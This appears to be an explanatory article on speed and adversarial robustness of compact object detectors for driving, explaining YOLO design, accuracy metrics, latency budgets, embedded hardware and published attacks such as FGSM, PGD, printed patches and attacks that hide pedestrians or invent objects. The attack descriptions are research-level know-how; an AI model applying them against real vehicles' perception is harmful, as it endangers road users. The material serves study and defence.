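# Speed and adversarial robustness in lightweight object detectors for driving, from YOLOv3-tiny to today's nano models

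## What does an object detector output, and how can it be attacked?

An object detector is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that tries to find every object of certain kinds in an image, such as cars, people or traffic signs. It returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class label and a score. Driver assistance and self-driving systems run detectors on the camera's video frame after frame, and a late result is of little use. This is one reason engineers use lightweight detectors, which have few parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and need few arithmetic operations per image. A family of detectors usually comes in several sizes, and the lightweight ones tend to have "tiny", "nano" or "small" in their names. YOLOv3-tiny, a much shortened version of the 2018 network YOLOv3, is an early example.

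An attacker can make an image-processing neural network give a confidently wrong answer by making carefully chosen changes to the picture, sometimes too small for a person to notice. A driving system could then miss a pedestrian or brake for a car that isn't there. Small networks may be easier to fool than large ones, but experiments have given conflicting results, partly because researchers measure the damage in different ways.

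### From a street image to a list of boxes

The YOLO family began with *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), which proposed a single-stage detector, a network that predicts boxes and classes for a whole image in one pass. YOLOv3 is a good example to follow step by step because so many attack papers use it.

Suppose a car's camera takes a picture of a street with a pedestrian on a crossing, a parked car and a stop sign. The software scales the picture to a fixed size, say 608 by 608 pixels, and passes it through many convolutional layers, which turn the pixels into coarser and coarser maps of visual features. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) makes predictions from these maps at three scales, which amounts to laying three grids over the picture, with 19, 38 and 76 cells on a side at this image size. Each cell predicts three candidate boxes, so there are 22,743 candidates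 for a picture with three objects.

For a network trained on COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs with 80 object classes, each candidate consists of 85 numbers. Four give the box's position and size, which the network predicts as corrections to a preset shape called an anchor box. For example, the width is $b_w = p_w e^{t_w}$, where $p_w$ is the anchor's width and $t_w$ is the network's output. The fifth number is the objectness, a score between 0 and 1 for whether the box contains any object. The remaining 80 are class scores. Redmon and Farhadi let these vary independently because some datasets have overlapping labels, such as "woman" and "person".

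*TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines the confidence of candidate $i$ as $\max_c \hat{C}_i \hat{p}_i^c$, the objectness times the highest class score. If a box around a pedestrian has an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" score of 0.8, its confidence is 0.72. A box on empty road might have an objectness of 0.01, which limits its confidence to at most 0.01 whatever its class scores are. The software drops every candidate below a confidence threshold. A threshold of 0.25, for example, keeps the pedestrian's box and removes nearly all the others.

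A detector usually produces several boxes for the same object, because neighbouring cells and anchors respond to it. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes these duplicates after the network has run. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*. Within each class, the software keeps the box with the highest confidence and discards any that overlap it by more than a set amount. It repeats this with the best remaining box until it has kept or discarded every box. The result is a short list, such as one person, one car and one stop sign. Redmon and colleagues' original YOLO produced only 98 candidates per image and could almost do without NMS, which added 2–3% to its accuracy score. Detectors that produce thousands of candidates have far more duplicates to remove.

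Newer detectors change parts of this scheme. YOLOv8 removed anchor boxes (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025, *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*). Some detectors have no separate objectness score and use the class score instead. *YOLOv10* (2024) introduced a training method that matches a single prediction to each object, so that there are no duplicates for NMS to remove. According to *YOLO26 vs. YOLOv8* (2026), YOLO11 through YOLO13 still used NMS for compatibility with existing tools, and YOLO26 dropped it. The nano and small models of YOLO27, which Sapkota and Karkee added to their review in September 2026, can run with or without NMS.

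A two-stage detector first generates proposals, regions that probably contain an object, and then classifies each proposal and refines its position, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. Faster R-CNN, the two-stage detector that appears most often in attack research, typically uses 300 proposals. Part of the computation runs once per proposal, so the running time depends on how many there are, as *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors* (2016) points out. The network in a single-stage detector does the same amount of arithmetic for an empty road as for a crowded one, and only the amount of clean-up afterwards varies.

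### Intersection over union and mean average precision

Researchers check a predicted box by comparing it with a box that a person drew around the object. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share divided by their combined area, counting the shared part once. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. The most common minimum IoU to count a prediction as correct is 0.5, which is the IoU of a box that is the right size but sits a third of its width too far to one side. People find it surprisingly hard to tell an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5 by eye, according to a study that Redmon and Farhadi quote.

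A box with the right class and enough overlap with a real object is a true positive. A box that matches no object is a false positive, and an object that no box matches is a false negative. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold lets in more boxes, which can raise recall but never lower it, and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold changes. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all the classes, usually on a scale from 0 to 100.

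Papers define mAP differently. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, average over classes and give 0.5 as the usual IoU threshold. Nguyen and colleagues reserve the term for an average over several IoU thresholds, and the COCO benchmark averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The definition can change which detector scores higher. In Redmon and Farhadi's comparison, one version of Faster R-CNN scores 34.9 to YOLOv3's 33.0 on the COCO average, but 55.7 to YOLOv3's 57.9 at a threshold of 0.5. YOLOv3 was good at finding objects but less good at aligning boxes with them, which only the stricter thresholds penalise.

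### Adversarial perturbations

During training, an algorithm measures the error in the network's output with a number called the loss, and adjusts the parameters to bring it down. In a detector like YOLOv3 the loss adds up errors in objectness, in box position and in class. An attacker turns the procedure round. The parameters stay fixed, and the attacker adjusts the image to push the loss up. In the notation of Winter and colleagues, the attacker looks for

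$$\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta, \theta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ the correct boxes and labels, and $\theta$ the network's parameters. The adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is the change to the image, with one entry for every colour value of every pixel. The condition on the right means that no entry may be larger than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. Digital images mostly store a colour value in 8 bits, as one of 256 levels, so papers often give $\varepsilon$ in steps of 1/255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move by eight levels, about 3% of the full range.

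In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation of why a change as small as 3% is enough. They started with a single linear unit, which multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of $m$, and the attacker changes every input by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the output, the output grows by $\varepsilon m n$. The limit $\varepsilon$ does not depend on the image's size, but the effect grows with the number of inputs, and a colour image of 608 by 608 pixels has more than a million. Random noise of the same strength has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs are close enough for the same reasoning to apply, and the attack they derived from it worked.

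That attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, \theta, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. The attacker computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. One of the networks in the 2014 paper misclassified 89.4% of attacked images of handwritten digits at a fairly large $\varepsilon$ of 0.25.

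The trouble with a single step is that the gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that is right at the start may be wrong further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, \theta, y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any pixel value more than $\varepsilon$ from its original back to that limit. FGSM is the special case of a single step with $\alpha = \varepsilon$. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD on image classifiers from many random starting points inside the permitted range, up to 100,000 for a single image. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that no attack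 using only gradients will do much better than PGD.

A robustness figure therefore depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it. In its review of these methods, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that FGSM underestimates the worst case. A network that withstands FGSM may still collapse under PGD. Mądry and colleagues did not rule out a much worse perturbation that PGD fails to find, so even a good result against PGD is an upper limit on the network's true robustness.

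The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ also needs checking, because an attack can exceed it. Winter and colleagues found that one attack on detectors uses $\varepsilon$ to limit the change at each step rather than the total change, and that another changes pixels by up to 7 levels when its nominal $\varepsilon$ is 5.

### Patches, and what the attacker knows

To add a faint perturbation to the whole picture, an attacker needs access to the image data somewhere between the camera and the network. An adversarial patch needs no such access, because it is a visible pattern that the attacker prints and sticks on a sign, a car or a shirt. The patch is limited in area, but its pixels can take almost any value. It is optimised in the same way as a faint perturbation, but it has to still work after it is printed and filmed by a camera. Attackers therefore commonly average the loss over many simulated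 changes in lighting and viewing angle, a technique called expectation over transformation. Thys and colleagues, as summarised by Nguyen and colleagues, also penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels.

Both FGSM and PGD need the gradient, which the attacker computes from the network's design and parameters. An attack with full knowledge of both is a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and see the resulting boxes. A grey-box attack uses partial knowledge, such as the design but not the parameters.

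An attacker without access to the target can still use gradients by preparing the attack on another network, called the surrogate, and hoping it also works on the target. When it does, the attack is said to transfer. Transfer is common but incomplete. Goodfellow and colleagues prepared attacked digits on a network they had trained to resist such attacks, then showed them to an ordinary network. It misclassified 40.9% of them, compared with 89.4% when it was attacked directly.

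Attacks can be harder to transfer when the surrogate and the target use different algorithms, such as SSD (another single-stage design) and Faster R-CNN, because the two may rely on different image features. Preparing the attack on several surrogates at once helps. Winter and colleagues report that current attacks transfer poorly to detectors that use transformers, a newer type of network. Still, pretrained YOLO models are free to download, so an attacker who guesses which one a manufacturer started from has a surrogate closely related to the target.

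### What a fooled detector outputs

An image classifier gives one label per picture, so an attack can only make that label wrong, but an attack on a detector has more possible goals. Chow and colleagues showed this by varying only the goal of a single white-box method, essentially PGD with ten steps and a budget of about 8/255. Their main tests used the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC, an older dataset with 20 classes, on which their YOLOv3 scored 83.4 mAP without an attack.

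To make objects vanish, they set an empty list as the target output and adjusted the image until the network's output came close to it. The mAP fell to 0.3. In the street picture, lowering the pedestrian's objectness from 0.9 to 0.2 is enough to remove the box. The "person" score is still 0.8, but the confidence is now 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is below the threshold of 0.25.

To make the detector invent objects, Chow and colleagues pushed its output as far as possible from the original detections. The detector then returned many false boxes with high confidence, and the mAP was 1.4. To make it mislabel objects, they kept the boxes but targeted wrong classes. In one picture, the detector labelled a stop sign as an umbrella. The mAP was 4.6 when the target was each object's second most likely class, and 1.7 when it was the least likely.

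These attacks compute a new perturbation for every image, which is too slow for live video. The vanishing attack took 0.37 seconds per image on a lighter YOLOv3. Chow and colleagues therefore also built a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern they could add to any image. It took eight hours to prepare and about a thousandth of a second to apply. It was weaker than the per-image attacks and left the main YOLOv3 with 14.2 mAP.

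Attacks can also misplace boxes. ShiftAttack, described in a survey by Winter and colleagues, raises the confidence of candidates that overlap an object poorly above that of the well-placed one, so NMS keeps a bad box and discards the good one. Other attacks slow the detector down. PhantomSponges, covered in the same survey, adds so many false candidates that NMS takes much longer to sort through them. A correct list of boxes may then arrive too late for the car to use.

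The mAP hardly distinguishes between these cases. Scores of 0.3 and 1.4 look about equally bad, but in one case the car detects no pedestrians and in the other it detects many obstacles that do not exist. Some papers report an attack success rate instead, but each defines success to suit its own attack. One paper that Winter and colleagues examined counts a mislabelled object as a success if the IoU is at least 0.3, while another requires 0.5 and adds a confidence threshold, so their percentages are not comparable.

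### Points lost and accuracy retained

It is also hard to compare the robustness of small and large detectors because their accuracy differs even without an attack. Suppose a small detector's mAP falls from 30 on unmanipulated images (its clean accuracy) to 12 under attack, while a large detector's falls from 50 to 25. The small detector looks more robust if we count the points lost (18 versus 25), but the large one looks more robust if we compare the share of clean accuracy retained (50% versus 40%).

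This also happens with real detectors. Chow and colleagues ran their vanishing attack on SSD300 and on a version of YOLOv3 that uses MobileNet, a lighter feature extractor. The losses and percentages below are calculated from their mAP figures.

| Detector | Clean mAP | mAP under attack | Points lost | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small detector (made-up figures) | 30 | 12 | 18 | 40% |
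| Large detector (made-up figures) | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| YOLOv3 with MobileNet | 72.5 | 0.6 | 71.9 | 1% |
| SSD300 | 78.1 | 5.6 | 72.5 | 7% |

SSD300 loses slightly more points, but it retains about nine times the share of its accuracy. (The two are different designs, so this pair is no evidence about size.)

Points lost is a poor measure for comparing detectors of different sizes because it favours weak ones. A detector that starts at 30 mAP cannot lose more than 30 points, however badly it fails. Retained accuracy, the mAP under attack divided by the clean mAP, corrects for the starting point but can hide low accuracy under attack. A detector that keeps 80% of a clean mAP of 20 has 16 left, while one that keeps half of 50 has 25 and is probably the better detector for a car under attack. Nguyen and colleagues list the plain mAP under attack as a separate measure, and in the made-up example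 the large detector scores higher on that too, by 25 to 12.

They also suggest borrowing a measure called effective robustness from research on image classifiers. A curve fitted across many models predicts accuracy under attack from clean accuracy, and a model's effective robustness is how far it lies above or below that curve. This measure comes closest to testing whether small detectors are more fragile than their lower accuracy would suggest, but fitting the curve requires results from many detectors under the same attack.

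## Why do driving systems use small detectors?

A car keeps moving while its detector processes a camera image. At 100 km/h it travels 0.8 m in 30 ms, 2.8 m in 100 ms and 8.3 m in 300 ms. A small detector shortens this delay, draws less power and leaves more of the car's computing capacity for other cameras and tasks, but it misses more objects, especially small and distant ones. Engineers therefore have to decide how much speed they need, which depends heavily on the chip.

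### The time budget

Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network...*, write the stopping distance of a car as

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + vL$$

where $v$ is the speed, $a$ the deceleration and $L$ the latency, the delay between taking the picture and acting on it. With hard braking at 8 m/s², a car at 100 km/h needs 48.2 m to stop even if $L$ is zero, so the 2.8 m that a latency of 100 ms adds may look minor.

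Latency matters more if an obstacle is exactly 48.2 m ahead. A car with no latency stops just in front of it. A car with a latency of 100 ms hits it at about 24 km/h, and one with 300 ms at about 42 km/h. The impact is this fast because a braking car loses more speed per metre as it slows.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving*, proposed that a self-driving system should process the traffic situation within 100 ms, at least ten times a second. They started from human reaction times. A driver takes about 600 ms to react to an expected interruption and 850 ms to an unexpected one, while the fastest possible human action takes 100–150 ms. The proposal also matched design figures from Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance systems, and from the self-driving car project at Udacity, an online school. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that the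 actual requirement was still largely undefined, so 100 ms is a design target, not a proven safety limit.

Detection can use only part of the 100 ms. In Lin and colleagues' system, a tracker follows the detected objects from frame to frame, another program combines their positions with the car's location, and a planner chooses the path. On a server with 16 processor cores and no graphics processor (GPU), detection alone took up to 7.7 seconds. Moving the heaviest steps to GPUs, which do this kind of arithmetic in parallel, made the whole system up to 169 times faster.

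That factor refers to the slowest runs. Lin and colleagues argued that designers of driving systems should look at the 99.99th-percentile latency, which only one image in 10,000 exceeds, rather than the average. A camera taking 30 pictures a second produces 10,000 in about five and a half minutes, so delays this rare still happen several times on an ordinary drive.

Weng and Yun tested the effect of latency in CARLA, a driving simulator. A single neural network steered and braked the car using images from one camera, and the researchers added delays. With up to 100 ms of delay, the car completed at least 92% of its routes. At 150 ms, collisions rose sharply, and at 200 ms, the car completed at most 8% of its routes and collided in 83–100% of runs.

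These percentages come from only 12 runs per configuration. At delays of 100 ms or more, Weng and Yun also lengthened the interval between commands to match the delay, so at 200 ms the car was acting on old images and correcting itself less often. The sharp drop near 150 ms may be specific to this network and these routes, but it is consistent with a target of about 100 ms.

### Scoring a detector against the present

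The usual accuracy score, mAP, ignores all of this because it compares the boxes with the image the detector received, however long the detector took. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, proposed comparing them with the world at the moment when the car needs them. Suppose a detector finishes its $j$-th list of boxes at time $s_j$. For the video frame at time $t_i$, the benchmark picks the list

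$$\varphi(t_i) = \arg\max_{j:\, s_j < t_i} s_j$$

which is the most recent one finished before $t_i$, and compares it with the objects' true positions at $t_i$. A detector that takes 700 ms is therefore always at least 700 ms out of date. Its boxes also stay in use for another 700 ms until the next list is ready, while 21 new frames arrive from a camera running at 30 frames per second.

Li and colleagues labelled driving videos from two American cities and tested detectors on 24 of them, about 15,000 frames. All the detectors ran on a GTX 1080 Ti, a desktop GPU. The input scale in the table is the width of the detector's input image as a share of the original 1,920 pixels.

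| Detector | Input scale | Time per image | Streaming mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Task Cascade (very accurate) | 1.0 | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| RetinaNet (fast) | 0.2 | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.5 | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| Mask R-CNN with scheduling | 0.5 | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| Mask R-CNN with scheduling and forecasting | 0.75 | 93 ms | 17.8 |

A detector of medium speed did best when delay was counted. Hybrid Task Cascade scored 38.0 by the usual method, but counting its delay cut that score by more than four fifths. RetinaNet, the fastest detector, did no better. It finished each image before the next one arrived, but only because it received images a fifth of the original width, and it scored 0.0 on small objects.

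Scheduling sometimes makes the detector wait. When it finishes an image, the newest frame may already be almost 33 ms old, so it can be better to wait a few milliseconds and start on a fresh one. Forecasting estimates each object's motion from earlier boxes and moves the box to where the object should be now. This takes less than 2 ms and makes up for part of the latency, so a slower, more accurate detector became the best choice once Li and colleagues added forecasting.

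Single-stage detectors have since become much faster at higher resolutions. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) points out that if a detector finishes within the interval between frames, its boxes are always compared with the next frame. On video at 30 frames per second, a detector that takes 5 ms therefore scores no better than an equally accurate one that takes 30 ms. *StreamYOLO* (2022) concludes that such detectors no longer require a trade-off between accuracy and speed. The best choice by this score is the most accurate detector that reliably finishes in time.

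Reliable timing is difficult because processing time varies. *DaDe* (2022) predicts the objects' positions at several future moments, so that the system can use whichever prediction fits the actual delay. The streaming score also doesn't measure the benefit of leaving a chip free for other work. A car can use the 25 ms that a faster detector saves to process images from a second camera or run the planner.

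### YOLOv3 and YOLOv3-tiny side by side

YOLOv3-tiny shows what a detector loses when its designers shrink it drastically. In the table below, accuracy, operations and frame rates come from Redmon's project page, *YOLO*, which describes the tiny version as a model for "constrained environments". The parameter counts come from *YOLOv3 in PyTorch > ONNX > CoreML > TFLite*, documentation from Ultralytics, a company that maintains its own version of YOLOv3. Figures that depend on image size are for a 416 by 416 pixel input.

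| | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3-tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, counting every processing step | 107 | 24 |
| Parameters | 61.9 million | 8.8 million |
| Prediction grids (cells per side) | 13, 26 and 52 | 13 and 26 |
| Candidate boxes | 10,647 | 2,535 |
| Operations per image | 65.9 billion | 5.6 billion |
| mAP at an IoU of 0.5 | 55.3 | 33.1 |
| Frames per second (Titan X GPU) | 35 | 220 |

YOLOv3 and YOLOv3-tiny both predict three boxes per grid cell. YOLOv3 has 3 × (13² + 26² + 52²) = 10,647 candidate boxes, and 8,112 of them, about three quarters, come from the 52 × 52 grid. YOLOv3-tiny lacks that grid, so it has 3 × (13² + 26²) = 2,535.

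Most of the saving in parameters and operations comes from the backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into features. Redmon and Farhadi named YOLOv3's backbone Darknet-53 after its 53 convolutional layers. It repeats one small block 23 times. Each block has two convolutional layers and a shortcut connection, which adds the block's input to its output and makes a deep network easier to train. YOLOv3-tiny instead uses a short stack of convolutional layers, with pooling layers between them to shrink the feature maps.

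YOLOv3-tiny has a seventh of YOLOv3's parameters, needs a twelfth of the operations, and keeps 60% of the mAP. On the stricter COCO average, it keeps 41%, scoring 17.6 to YOLOv3's 43.3 when Ultralytics tested both networks at 640 by 640 pixels.

YOLOv3-tiny's gain in speed over YOLOv3 is smaller than its reduction in operations. On the Titan X, it was about six times as fast. In Ultralytics' test on a V100, a server GPU, it took 1.2 ms per image and YOLOv3 took 4.1 ms, so it was only 3.4 times as fast, although it still used one-twelfth as many operations.

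Driving systems use small detectors because cars have weaker chips than desktop computers, and many tasks share those chips. With a desktop GPU and a single camera, there is little reason to choose the tiny version. The full YOLOv3 took about 29 ms per image at this resolution on the Titan X, which is less than the time between two frames of ordinary video.

### What a coarser grid does to distant objects

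With an input of 416 by 416 pixels, the cells of the finest grid are 8 pixels wide in YOLOv3 and 16 in YOLOv3-tiny. A car can stop from 100 km/h in about 50 m. At that distance, a camera with a 60-degree field of view and a picture 1,920 pixels wide records a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide as about 57 by 17 pixels. Shrinking the picture to a width of 416 pixels reduces the pedestrian to about 12 by 4, small enough to fit inside one of YOLOv3-tiny's cells.

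YOLOv3-tiny can still find this pedestrian, because a cell can predict a box smaller than itself. But the cell's features describe an area at least 16 pixels wide, most of which is background. If several people stand close together, the cell also has only three boxes for all of them. YOLOv3's finest grid has smaller cells and uses features from an earlier layer, which retain more fine detail.

Redmon and Farhadi reported that YOLOv3 scored 18.3 mAP on small objects, up from 5.0 for YOLOv2, while the score for large objects rose only from 35.5 to 41.9. They attributed the improvement to predicting at several scales, but YOLOv3 also had a much larger backbone, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the finest grid.

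Shrinking the image has a similar effect. In Weng and Yun's driving simulations, reducing the input to 75% of its original width and height led to many more traffic-light violations, but the car kept to its lane about as well as before. Traffic lights are only a few pixels wide, while lane markings run across much of the picture.

They then had the network use the smaller image by default and switch to the full one within 5 m of a traffic light. In one set of runs, red-light violations fell from 42 with the smaller image alone to 15 with switching. The simulator supplied the positions of the lights, but a real car would need a detailed map for this. The result suggests that a fast, coarse detector is good enough for much of a journey but not all of it.

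### Power, heat and several cameras on one chip

A larger computer could run a larger detector, but it would have to run on the car's electricity. Lin and colleagues considered a computer with one ordinary processor and three GPUs, drawing about 1 kW. It would have to sit in the passenger cabin, because such chips cannot withstand the temperatures outside it, which can reach 105 °C. Without extra cooling, the computer would warm the cabin air by 10 °C in a minute. Air conditioning uses 77 W for every 100 W of heat it removes. Lin and colleagues estimated that the computer alone would shorten the range of an electric Chevrolet Bolt by 6%, and that data storage and cooling would bring the total loss to 11.5%.

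Embedded chips use far less power than desktop GPUs, but they are slower. The Jetson AGX Xavier, a module that Nvidia designed for robots and vehicles, draws about 30 W. YOLOv3-tiny takes under 5 ms per image on a Titan X, a desktop GPU. The developer of *trt yolo ros*, a package for running YOLO on robots, gives rough figures of 30 ms on a Xavier at 416 by 416 pixels and 135 ms on the smaller Jetson Nano, though better-optimised software might be faster. A car at 100 km/h travels 3.8 m in 135 ms.

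A more detailed account comes from TIER IV, a Japanese company that develops self-driving software. In the talk *Edge AIのためのDNN推論処理の最適化* ("Optimising neural network inference for edge AI"), Umeda (2023) described a system with four Xaviers, three for detecting moving objects and one for traffic lights. Its detector was YOLOX-Tiny, a small version of a 2021 successor to YOLOv3. The network took 11 ms to process an image of 960 by 608 pixels. Preparing each image took another 5 ms, and NMS and the other steps afterwards took about 1 ms. Two cameras shared one chip, so the network alone needed 22 ms for each pair of images.

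Umeda found that YOLOX-Tiny used only about 9% of the GPU's peak computing rate. The chip works most efficiently when the number of feature maps in a layer is a multiple of 32, but YOLOX-Tiny's layers use multiples of 24. The next size up, YOLOX-S, needs 1.76 times as many operations but took hardly any longer to run. A small network can leave much of a chip idle, which also helps to explain why YOLOv3-tiny's speed advantage is smaller than its reduction in operations.

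TIER IV therefore replaced YOLOX-Tiny with a modified YOLOX-S. The engineers simplified some of its layers, moved the image preparation to the GPU and stored the network's numbers as 8-bit integers, which the chip processes faster than the 16-bit numbers used before. The new network took 5.3 ms. They then used the time saved to make the detector more accurate by adding layers and enlarging the image to 960 by 960 pixels. This version needed nearly five times as many operations as YOLOX-Tiny but ran slightly faster, at 10 ms, and scored about 10 mAP points higher on TIER IV's own data.

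Converting the detector to 8-bit numbers with the recommended method in Nvidia's software lowered its score by 11 mAP points on a public driving dataset, and it stopped recognising distant objects. Other conversion methods avoided most of the loss.

Umeda expected that one Jetson Orin, a newer module that draws about 60 W, could replace the four Xaviers and run six to eight of these detectors. That would halve the power use, and the manufacturer would buy and install one chip instead of four. Sharing a processor is also why engineers try to save milliseconds even when a single detector is fast enough. If eight cameras share one processor and each needs a result within 33 ms, each detector has about 4 ms.

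### Newer versions of the YOLO family

A newer detector can be more accurate than an older one with more parameters. Ultralytics also tested YOLOv5l, the large model of a later generation, which scored 48.2 on the COCO average with 47 million parameters and took 3.7 ms per image. The full YOLOv3 scored 43.3 with 61.9 million parameters and took 4.1 ms.

YOLOv3-tiny differs from a recent full-size detector in size, design and training, so an experiment that compares their robustness can't easily separate the effect of size from the effects of design and training. Comparing the nano, small and large models of one generation is a cleaner test of size.

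### Which detectors does Autoware use?

Most car manufacturers do not publish their software, but the documentation of Autoware, an open-source self-driving system that TIER IV helps to develop, gives some idea of how the role of compact detectors has changed. An older package, *tensorrt yolo*, offered YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and YOLOv4-tiny for detecting objects in camera images. Its successor, *tensorrt yolox*, downloads YOLOX-Tiny as a sample model and runs NMS on the GPU together with the network. A later version of the documentation adds larger models related to TIER IV's modified YOLOX-S, some of which also label every pixel with a class such as road, building or vehicle.

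Autoware uses a separate detector for traffic lights. It first estimates from a map where in the image a light should appear, and a YOLOX-S network then finds the light's exact position within that region. TIER IV fine-tuned this network on about 17,000 images of Japanese traffic lights. Autoware's current guide, *Training and deploying models*, still explains how to train such a detector.

Newer Autoware models combine several cameras and locate objects in three dimensions. One of them, BEVDet, merges six camera images into a view from above, according to Autoware. Another, StreamPETR, also uses information from earlier frames. Autoware reports that it takes about 26 ms on an RTX 3090, which is a powerful desktop GPU, not an embedded chip.

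Some networks take over several stages of driving at once. The network in Autoware's *tensorrt vad* turns camera images directly into a path for the car, with detected objects as a by-product. Its developers trained it only on simulated driving and say that it is unsuitable for real vehicles. Autoware's *METEOR* performs 12 tasks in one pass, including ordinary two-dimensional detection, but no component yet connects it to the rest of Autoware.

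Multi-camera networks can therefore do part of the work of compact detectors, but Autoware's all-in-one networks are not yet ready for its vehicles. Autoware still has a clear use for small detectors for narrow tasks such as finding traffic lights. But its documentation only lists the available models, and a company that builds a vehicle with Autoware may choose others.

YOLOv3-tiny is now mainly a research stand-in for the compact detectors in vehicles. It is convenient for experiments because its parameters are free to download and it runs on almost any computer. But it has anchor boxes, a separate objectness score and an NMS step, which many newer detectors have changed or dropped, and an attack may exploit those parts. A successful attack on YOLOv3-tiny is therefore only weak evidence that the same attack would work on the detector in a current car.

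## Why might a smaller network be easier to fool?

A small network may be easier to fool than a large one in two ways. After ordinary training, which uses only unmanipulated images, it may lose more of its accuracy under attack. It may also gain less from adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist attacks by training it on attacked images.

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. It shows fairly consistently that very small classifiers gain less from adversarial training than larger ones do. Results conflict on whether they are easier to fool after ordinary training.

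### A more complicated boundary

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. Its capacity, roughly its number of parameters, limits how complex the borders between these regions can be. Mądry and colleagues illustrated the problem with two groups of points that a straight line can separate. A small square around each point represents all the images an attacker can reach within the perturbation budget. The line cuts through some of the squares, so an attacker can push those points across it. A border that avoids every square has to bend, and a network needs more capacity to represent it.

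"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tests the effect of network size on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The smallest network had two convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters, followed by a layer of 64 units, and each larger network doubled those numbers. After ordinary training, the larger networks withstood one-step attacks better, especially when the attacks could change each pixel only slightly. This is weak evidence about stronger attacks such as PGD.

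Adversarial training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, \theta, y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training has an inner part, which attacks the network, and an outer part, which adjusts the network to reduce the damage. When Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner part, their small networks ended up giving the same answer for every picture, although ordinary training had taught them to read digits. An attacker can't change a constant answer, but a network that always gives the same answer is useless.

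In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training failed on their smallest network. After ordinary training, the network recognised 98.25% of unmanipulated digits and 0% of attacked ones. After adversarial training, it scored 11.35% on both. That is exactly the share of 1s among the test digits, so the network had probably learned to answer "1" every time. Adversarial training worked only on networks at least four times as wide.

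Ye and colleagues then took the network that was four times as wide and removed filters from it during adversarial training, until it was as small as the one that had failed. The pruned network recognised 96.22% of unmanipulated digits and 89.41% of attacked ones. A network of the smallest size could therefore represent a robust classifier, but training from scratch had not produced one. This is encouraging for lightweight detectors because a car only has to run the finished network, although reading digits is far easier than finding pedestrians.

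### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a theorem that links size to smoothness. Their measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A low constant means that small perturbations have small effects. For a network $f$ with $p$ parameters, trained on $n$ examples with $d$ input values each, the theorem gives

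$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\ge\; \tilde{\Omega}\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the labels, $\gamma$ is how far the network's average squared training error is below $\sigma^2$, and $\tilde{\Omega}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. A network can fit $n$ examples with about $n$ parameters, but it needs about $nd$ to fit them smoothly.

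The theorem rests on three assumptions. First, the network's output must vary smoothly with its parameters, whose values must not be extremely large. Second, the labels must contain some noise, and the network must fit them more closely than the noise justifies, so it has partly memorised them. Third, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function has nearly the same value on most of them. High-dimensional Gaussian data have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

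The proof relies on isoperimetry, which implies that a function with a small Lipschitz constant $L$ barely varies across most inputs. Such a function is unlikely to match noisy labels that do vary, and the probability that it matches all $n$ of them is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so the probability that any of them matches all the labels is at most about $e^{p - nd/L^2}$. This is negligible unless $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

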